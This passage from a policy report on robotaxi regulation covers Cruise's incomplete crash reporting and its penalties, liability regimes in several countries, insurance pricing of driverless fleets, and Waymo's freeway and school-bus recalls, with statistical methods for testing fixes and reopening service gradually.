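The DMV heard about the dragging from another agency, received the full video on 13 October and suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. Cruise's ten-day report to NHTSA had also left out the dragging, because nobody had told the paralegal who filed the report to include it. Cruise first described the dragging in an official report to NHTSA a month after the crash.

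Quinn Emanuel interviewed 88 people and examined more than 205,000 documents. It blamed poor leadership, weak coordination and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators. Managers had been preoccupied with early news reports that left out the Nissan, and nobody was clearly in charge. More than 200 people passed through the online "war room". Cruise took more than a week to speak to the remote assistants who had been connected to the car, one of whom had reportedly been able to see and hear the bumps.

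The firm concluded that the evidence it had reviewed so far did not establish that staff had set out to mislead regulators. It also noted some evidence that two senior employees were relieved that the DMV had not noticed the dragging. Cruise and its owner, General Motors, had commissioned the review, and the firm did not interview the regulators, whose accounts differ from those of Cruise staff on some points. For example, Cruise staff said they had offered the CPUC the video on 3 October, but the official who later requested it said in a sworn statement to the CPUC that Cruise had never offered it to them.

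Ten months after the review, Cruise accepted responsibility for a criminal charge of giving NHTSA a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence its investigation. *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California) describes the agreement, under which prosecutors deferred the case for three years. Regulators should not treat a company's own review as conclusive, because it can be thorough about events and still be too generous about motives.

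Cruise paid the CPUC $112,500, the maximum penalty of $7,500 for each of the 15 days it withheld information, according to Claims Journal (2024). It also paid $1.5 million to NHTSA and a $500,000 criminal fine. The three payments total about $2.1 million, roughly a quarter of the $8 million it reportedly paid the injured woman (SFist, 2024).

Losing the permit hurt Cruise far more. Cruise took its cars off the road nationwide, and General Motors replaced nearly all of Cruise's management and laid off almost a quarter of the nearly 4,000 staff there (Fortune, 2024). In December 2024, General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business.

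Quinn Emanuel recommended that a regulatory lawyer and either a safety chief or a senior engineer approve every crash report. A regulator can also protect itself by asking direct questions in the first call, such as whether the car moved after it first touched the person and who has watched the whole video.

### Who answers for the driving

After an ordinary crash, the police and courts look first at the driver. A robotaxi has no driver, so the law has to assign the driver's responsibilities to someone else.

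Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the government will authorise a vehicle to drive itself only if a company, usually its manufacturer or software developer, takes responsibility for how it drives. If the car breaks traffic law, the regulator can fine that company, order changes or withdraw the authorisation. A licensed operator is responsible for running any service that has nobody in the car to take over.

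Germany also requires a technical supervisor, a qualified person who can switch the car off from a distance or approve a manoeuvre it proposes. The supervisor doesn't drive the car or watch it constantly. If the car kills or injures someone, its keeper, usually the operator, must pay up to €10 million per crash, even if nobody was at fault. The keeper must insure the supervisor as well.

California police used to have no simple way to cite a car without a driver. Since July 2026, an officer who sees one break a traffic law can issue a notice of noncompliance to the company. The notice itself carries no fine, but it gives the DMV a record of violations to consult when it reviews a permit.

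Civil claims in the United States mostly rely on older law. An injured person can argue that the company was negligent, meaning it took less care than it should have, or that the product was defective. In California, a design can be defective if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, or if its risks outweigh its benefits.

The best-known recent verdict concerns Tesla's Autopilot, a Level 2 system. In 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla with Autopilot on in Key Largo, Florida, when he bent down to look for a dropped phone. The car went through a junction at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and injuring Dillon Angulo, who were standing beside it. In August 2025 a jury found Tesla 33% responsible. It awarded about $43 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages against the company, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds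 $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026).

The trial judge upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla's appeal was still pending in August. Three states have asked the appeals court to throw out the verdict or at least limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. That limit would reduce the punitive damages to about $128 million. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) objects that the verdict would make carmakers liable for leaving out features that are not standard in the industry.

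The jury assigned two-thirds of the responsibility to McGee, so the case is a poor guide to what a robotaxi company would owe when no driver shares the blame. The Chamber's objection could matter more. After a crash like Cruise's, a lawyer might argue that the car should have had a sensor underneath to detect a trapped person, and the company could reply that no such sensor was standard.

### One pedestrian's claim

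Suppose a woman suffers the same kind of crash today, and the first driver is never found. Her medical bills and lost earnings come to 1 million, and a court values her pain and suffering at another 1 million. The court finds her 20% responsible for crossing against the signal, the missing driver 40% and the robotaxi 40%. Doctors cannot separate the injuries from the two collisions.

In California, she sues the company. She has to show negligence or a defect, and she needs the company's software records and expert witnesses to do so. She would have a strong case on the dragging and a weaker one on the first contact. If she wins, the company must cover the missing driver's share of her financial losses but not of her pain and suffering:

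(1,000,000 × 80%) + (1,000,000 × 40%) = 1,200,000

In Britain, once the new system is fully in force, she claims against the insurer of the authorised car. She has to show that the car at least partly caused the accident while driving itself, but not that anyone was negligent or that the software had a defect. The insurer pays for everything except her own share:

2,000,000 × 80% = 1,600,000

The insurer can then try to recover money from the software company or the missing driver. The British approach therefore leaves the hardest technical argument to two companies that can afford experts, rather than to her.

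She might still receive less money in Britain, because its courts award far less for pain and suffering than American juries do. In California, the threat of a trial can also produce a large settlement, as it may have in the Cruise case. But when a case settles, the court usually doesn't rule on whether the software was defective.

### Pricing a fleet in a new city

Whoever is liable will want insurance, and an insurer has to set a price before the fleet has driven a mile in the new city. Jang's insurance model starts with credibility theory, a standard method for deciding how much to trust a small amount of local data:

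estimated rate = *Z* × city's own rate + (1 − *Z*) × average rate

*Z* is a weight between 0 and 1 that rises as experience in the city accumulates. Jang applied the method to 648 Waymo crashes in the federal reports from June 2025 to April 2026. These occurred over an estimated 116 million miles, an average of 5.59 crashes per million miles.

| City | Crashes per million miles | *Z* | Estimated rate |
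|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco | 6.98 | 0.39 | 6.14 |
| Phoenix | 2.90 | 0.46 | 4.37 |
| Los Angeles | 7.23 | 0.32 | 6.11 |
| Austin | 10.15 | 0.12 | 6.12 |

Austin looks the most dangerous, but its data get little weight, so its estimate moves most of the way back to the average. This adjustment is sensible because Jang divided the miles by each city's share of Waymo's total since the service began, which probably gives a newer market like Austin too few miles and so too high a rate.

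*Z* is zero for a new city, so the basic method gives it the average. Jang's fuller model also accounts for how similar cities are in roads, pedestrians and past crashes. Boston scores 0.87 for similarity to San Francisco on a scale from 0 to 1, so San Francisco's record counts most in Boston's forecast.

The model's central forecasts are 1.18 crashes per million miles for Boston, 0.98 for Denver and 0.68 for Miami. An insurer should not use these without adjustment, because they are far below the rate in every city where Waymo has a record. They are probably low because they leave out the effect of the software version that drove most of the miles. In the model, that version increases reported crashes roughly sixfold. Multiplying Boston's figure by six gives about 7, almost the same as San Francisco's rate.

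The ranges are also very wide. Miami's runs from 0.05 to 11.3, so the forecast rules out very little. When Jang tested the model by hiding one city at a time, the similarity scores did not clearly improve its predictions. Simulations suggested that a reliable test of whether the scores help would need about 12 cities.

Most reported crashes never lead to a claim, so the insurer has to estimate the number of claims from the number of crashes. Waymo's earlier record of 11 claims in 25.3 million miles is about 0.43 per million, or one claim for every 13 crashes at the average rate above. The claim and crash rates come from different periods, so this ratio is only a rough guide. If a Boston fleet drove 10 million miles in its first year and had 70 reported crashes, it would have five or six claims. At an assumed $50,000 each, they would cost just under 3 cents a mile.

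Rare disasters could cost more than all the ordinary claims. One $8 million settlement every 200 million miles would add 4 cents a mile, and Cruise had its first such settlement after little more than 5 million miles. A faulty update could also produce dozens of claims in one night. An insurer could limit its total payout for any one software fault, or charge less if the company tries each update on a small part of the fleet first. If the insurer sets a limit, the city should check that the company has enough money to pay any claims above it.

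## Restricting a service, testing the fix and reopening

Insurance and liability law deal with harm after it has happened. Waymo reported no injuries or collisions in its 2026 freeway incidents, so nobody had a claim to make. California's DMV still had to decide how much of the service to stop and what evidence it would require before letting the cars return.

### Choosing a restriction

A good restriction keeps the service out of the dangerous situation and limits little else. The table lists responses roughly from mildest to most severe. The triggers are suggestions, and the state powers are California's.

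| Response | Suggested trigger | Who can order it |
|---|---|---|
| Local exclusion | A fire or crash scene, or repeated failures at one place or time of day | Emergency officials for a temporary zone, the DMV or the company for a longer one |
| Ban on one type of road | The same dangerous behaviour returns there after a fix | The DMV or the company |
| Cap on the fleet | Remote staff or roadside crews cannot keep up | The DMV or the company |
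| Pause of the whole service | A fault that could affect any trip, or whose extent nobody knows yet | The company within minutes, or the DMV by immediate suspension |
| Software recall | A safety defect, even one the company has already fixed | The company files it, and NHTSA can order one |
| Loss of the permit | The company misleads the regulator, or narrower limits have failed | The DMV for driving, the state utilities commission for carrying passengers |

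A recall's severity depends on its remedy. The recall over police hand signals took no cars off the road, because Waymo had finished the software update 13 days before it filed. The flood recall began with limits on where and when the cars could drive.

California's previous rule, in Justia's *California Code of Regulations*, let the DMV suspend or revoke a permit, as it did with Cruise. The rules the DMV adopted on 28 April 2026 add milder options. According to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), the department can now limit a fleet's size, location, speed and hours of service, restrict the weather in which it drives, or require a test driver in the car.

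Under its rules, the California DMV normally has to give 30 days' notice before restricting a service, but it can act at once against an "imminent hazard". The company then has five days to ask for a hearing, which must be held within 21 days of the request. The restriction stays in force during this time. To have it lifted, the company submits data on how it has dealt with the problem, and the DMV decides whether it is satisfied. The rules set no numerical threshold for that decision, so the DMV has to judge how much evidence is enough.

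### The freeway case

Waymo opened freeway rides to the public in November 2025. The table combines later news reports with Waymo's recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026).

| 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | On six occasions, Waymos drive past ramp-closure signs into planned roadworks in Phoenix. Waymo restricts freeway driving until it has improved how it handles closures |
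| 18 May | Seven Waymos drive between cones into closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area |
| 19 May | Waymo restricts freeway driving again |
| 8 June | Its Safety Board decides to recall 3,871 vehicles, and Waymo files the recall on 17 June |
| 16 to 29 June | Waymo installs new software, and begins to resume freeway driving on 25 June |
| 29 July | Public freeway rides resume, starting in Phoenix |
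| September | Waymo adds freeway rides in Austin |
| 1 October to 6 November | Eight closed-lane incidents |
| 6 November | A Waymo tries to pass a police traffic break in San Francisco |
| 9 November | Three more closed-lane incidents |
| 11 November | California bars driverless Waymos from its freeways, and Waymo stops freeway rides nationwide |
| 19 November | Waymo files a recall covering 4,488 vehicles over closed freeway lanes |

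The DMV's spokesman told Kelety that three cars entered the closure near Burlingame on 5 November (*Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*, 2026). Rivers reports that Waymo's recall documents list three incidents on 9 November. These may be the same three cars with one date wrong, or two separate events.

November's failures were the third round, after the Phoenix incidents in April and further failures in May. After April, Waymo changed how it kept track of planned closures. In May, the cars drove between cones because the software gave too much weight to avoiding other freeway hazards, failed to recognise the roadworks, or both. The June software was meant to recognise construction zones better, give them higher priority and slow the car when it might be in one. In July, Waymo said publicly that the update included "advanced scene recognition" and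 changes to routing, according to SFist's *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall* (2026).

Each round of changes addressed the latest way cars had entered closed lanes, and then cars entered closed lanes again. A test of the next fix should therefore cover every kind of closure, including those the cars have handled well so far.

Nobody outside Waymo can tell whether the software got worse in October, because Waymo has not published how many closures its cars encountered. Waymo had readmitted riders gradually through an interest list, as Engadget's *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (2026) reports, and then added Austin, so its cars may have encountered more closures than before. Eleven entries into closures in 40 days would be a poor result if the cars encountered 1,000 closures and a much better one if they encountered 100,000.

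California's order restricts Waymo's permits for carrying the public and for driverless testing, and it has no end date, according to Freedom Bunker (2026). Waymo can keep testing on freeways with a specialist behind the wheel. The DMV wants evidence that the cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other roadway situations, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*.

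Koopman called the ban "more of a firm hand than we've seen before" and welcomed it, in WFTV's *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on US freeways* (2026). The ban was proportionate. The DMV had already seen a company restriction and a recall fail to stop the behaviour, and workers can be on foot in a closed lane. The ban also applied only to freeways, where the failures had happened, and left the rest of the service, more than half a million trips a week, running.

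### The school-bus case

A similar problem led to Waymo's school-bus recall of December 2025. Waymo had designed its cars to avoid holding up buses and other priority vehicles. According to Waymo's filing with NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), a software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. Afterwards, a car stopping for a school bus could calculate that it was in the bus's way and drive on while the red lights were still flashing.

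Waymo found the first known case, from 22 September, through its own monitoring. On 30 October it decided to send out a fix ahead of the normal release schedule, and every car had it by 17 November. The Safety Board decided on a recall on 2 December, after looking at how often human drivers pass school buses illegally.

The Austin school district reported five more incidents in November, after Waymo said it had updated the software, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). Some of those cars may not have had the update yet, because Waymo installed it in stages. An investigator therefore needs to know each car's software version as well as the date of the incident.

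On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, which is an investigation into whether a recall remedy worked. It did so because most of the incidents it had counted happened after the fix was complete. The query covers 2,895 vehicles. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*.

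Both statements can be true. The fix of November 2025 may have been inadequate, and a later change may have worked.

Waymo's reply suggests that the citation rate fell sharply. The company received 12 citations linked to the defect between 25 September and 14 November 2025, or about 1.6 a week. At that rate it would have received about 33 in the roughly 20 school weeks between the start of April and early November 2026, leaving out the summer, so receiving none is very unlikely to be luck. By the rule of three, the rate has probably fallen by at least 90%, provided that police and schools kept looking as hard as before.

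But a citation requires somebody to see the car and report it, and the first known case led to no citation. Even a 90% fall from a high rate could leave a rate that parents would find unacceptable.

The fix also addressed only one cause. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025) reports six incidents in Atlanta since May, but the faulty release reached most of the fleet in mid-September. Any incident before then must have had another cause. According to NHTSA, the Waymo in the case that led to its first investigation came out of a side street, crossed in front of the bus near children who were getting off, and turned left around it. In January 2026 a car passed a bus after a remote assistant gave it a wrong answer. Correcting the software's estimate of whether the car is in the way might not prevent either kind of incident.

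### How to test a fix

According to NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025), NHTSA had to infer in 2025 that there had probably been earlier bus incidents, partly because the fleet drove 2 million miles a week. Nobody had given the agency a count of how often the cars met a loading bus. A test of the remedy should start with that count.

The regulator first has to define an encounter. For school buses, it might begin when a car comes within 200 feet of a bus that has its red lights flashing or its stop arm out, on a road where the law requires the car to stop. It ends when the lights are off and the arm is back in. The car fails if it passes the bus or crosses in front of it before then, whatever the cause. This definition covers cars coming from side streets, cars given wrong advice by remote staff, and cars that stop but set off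 again too soon.

The next step is to count how often the cars encounter stopped school buses. As with closed lanes, this count can't depend on what the cars detect. The school district can supply the time and place of each stop from the buses' records, and an independent analyst can match these with the cars' positions.

The tolerable rate is a judgement about how many illegal passes a city will accept. Suppose Austin has 300 Waymos and each meets a loading school bus once every five school days. That makes 60 encounters a day, or 10,800 in a 180-day school year.

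| Tolerable failure rate | Illegal passes a year at that rate | Clean encounters needed | Time needed in Austin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 108 | 300 | 5 school days |
| 1 in 1,000 | About 11 | 3,000 | 50 school days |
| 1 in 10,000 | About 1 | 30,000 | 500 school days |

The third column is calculated using the rule of three at 95% confidence. A company can show within a week that a very bad fault has become less bad, but showing that failures are as rare as one in 10,000 takes nearly three school years in one city. Testing across ten similar cities could shorten that to 50 school days. The sample should also include enough side streets, dark mornings and wide roads, because 3,000 easy encounters would reveal little about how the cars handle difficult ones.

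A test that allows no failures will reject many good fixes. If the limit is one failure in 1,000 encounters and the true rate after a fix is one in 10,000, the fleet still has only a 74% chance of completing 3,000 encounters without a failure. It is usually worth running a longer test of 4,750 encounters that allows one failure, because it gives the same confidence that the limit is met and the same fix would pass 92% of the time.

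The regulator has to set these numbers before the test begins. Otherwise a company could restart the count after each failure until it had a clean run. Software that fails on average once in 1,000 encounters has a 5% chance of passing the 3,000-encounter test, but about an even chance of passing at least once in 14 attempts. If the company changes the software after a failure, it can fairly start a new count, but it should also report the abandoned one.

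The operator should test the fix before its driverless cars operate around children again. It can begin on a closed course with a real school bus, then run the new software on recordings of every known failure. After that, it can test the cars with safety drivers on normal school bus routes. If a safety driver brakes because the car started moving too early, that counts as a failure even if the car never passed the bus. After the service reopens, the operator should keep counting driverless cars' encounters with school buses.

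### Recalls for software that keeps changing

American recall law dates from when mechanics fixed defects by replacing parts, but robotaxi companies can update the software in a whole fleet in days, often before they file any paperwork. In 2025 Waymo recalled 1,212 vehicles that had trouble detecting chains and gates, several months after it had updated them all. NBC Washington's *Waymo issues recall for 1,200 driverless vehicles over minor crashes* explains that the law required the recall because a manufacturer must give notice of a safety defect even if it has already fixed it.

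Recall notices are useful to outsiders even when the company owns every car and has no customers to notify. Waymo disclosed in its filings that a routine update had caused the school-bus failures, and that the Phoenix incidents came before the Bay Area ones. A recall also gives NHTSA a stated remedy to check, and it is now checking the school-bus fix.

Recall law treats a remedy as finished once every car has it, even though a later software release can undo it. The school-bus fault arrived with an ordinary release that changed something else, and it could return the same way. Waymo has said it supports further discussion of recall procedures for software that companies update over time, according to EcoloAuto's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo*. Attaching a permanent test to each recall would help. The company would keep its recorded encounters, test every later release against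 them before installing it, and report any new failures by software version.

A stricter alternative is to require approval for every software release. California already requires approval before a company adds a type of road, a new area or a new vehicle model, changes its hours, or raises the top speed by more than 15 mph, but not for new software alone. Requiring it for all software would probably do more harm than good, because the DMV can take 30 working days just to say whether an application is complete. Waymo took 18 days from deciding on the school-bus fix to installing it everywhere, and waiting for approval would have kept the faulty version on the road longer.

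Another part of California's rules could discourage prompt recalls, because the DMV can immediately suspend any vehicle with an open recall on its automated driving system. Waymo's November recall over closed lanes apparently covers its whole fleet and has no final remedy, so the DMV may have had grounds to stop every Waymo in the state. It has sensibly kept to the freeway ban. But a company that fears suspension has a reason to delay filing until the fix is ready. The DMV could remove much of that reason by announcing that it will not suspend vehicles whose operator files early and accepts an interim limit that keeps them away from the danger.

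### When a restriction does more harm

The Austin school district wanted Waymo to pause its service during school hours, but Waymo refused. The pause would have run from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m., according to KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping* (2025). The district's police chief said Waymo disagreed with the district's risk assessment, Wilkins reports in *Waymo’s Software Patch to Not Run Down Children Getting Off School Buses*.

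The effect of such an exclusion on injury crashes can be estimated. Suppose it removes 3 million miles of Waymo driving over a school year, half of them with passengers, and all those passengers travel with human drivers instead. Waymo's cars in Austin have had 0.52 injury crashes per million miles, and the two human benchmarks for the city are 2.12 and 3.25.

Waymo: 3 × 0.52 ≈ 1.6 injury crashes

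Human drivers: 1.5 × 2.12 ≈ 3.2, or 1.5 × 3.25 ≈ 4.9

The exclusion would cause roughly two or three extra injury crashes a year, though this estimate is based on few Waymo crashes, and some passengers would take a bus or stay at home. Most of the injuries would be minor, whereas a car that hits a child beside a school bus could kill her. A district should know about the extra crashes, but it might reasonably accept them for a few weeks while Waymo tested a fix.

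The district could also ask for a smaller exclusion. If the exclusion covered only streets with a bus stop, for a few minutes around each scheduled pickup, it might remove a tenth of those miles. There would then be one extra injury crash every three to six years, and the exclusion would still prevent most of the encounters with loading buses. It would mainly miss late buses, but the district could reduce that problem by sharing their live positions.

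This argument is weaker for freeways. Waymo's published safety comparison leaves them out, so nobody knows how many injuries its freeway driving prevents. Koopman expects the ban to hurt Waymo's airport business most. Some airport passengers will switch to human drivers, and others will take a slower ride through city streets, which have more junctions and pedestrians.

### Reopening in steps

The choice is not between a full ban and a full return. A regulator can let the amount of driving grow with the evidence. By the rule of three, the failure rate after *n* clean closures is probably below 3/*n*. To keep the expected number of entries in the next three months to one at most, the regulator can allow the fleet to meet *n*/3 closures in that time:

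(*n* ÷ 3) × (3 ÷ *n*) = 1

After 3,000 clean closures with safety drivers, Waymo could run driverless cars on freeways as long as they encountered no more than 1,000 closures a quarter. After 30,000, the limit could rise to 10,000. Waymo could stay within the limit by using fewer cars or by avoiding planned roadworks, most of which are in the road authority's schedule. It could also continue supervised testing to gather evidence faster than it could from the driverless cars alone.

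One expected entry per quarter may be too many where road workers are on foot, and the DMV could set the limit at a tenth of that. After any entry, the service should also go back a step until Waymo has explained what happened. Waymo would know in advance how much testing each extension requires, and road crews would know how much risk the state had accepted on their behalf.
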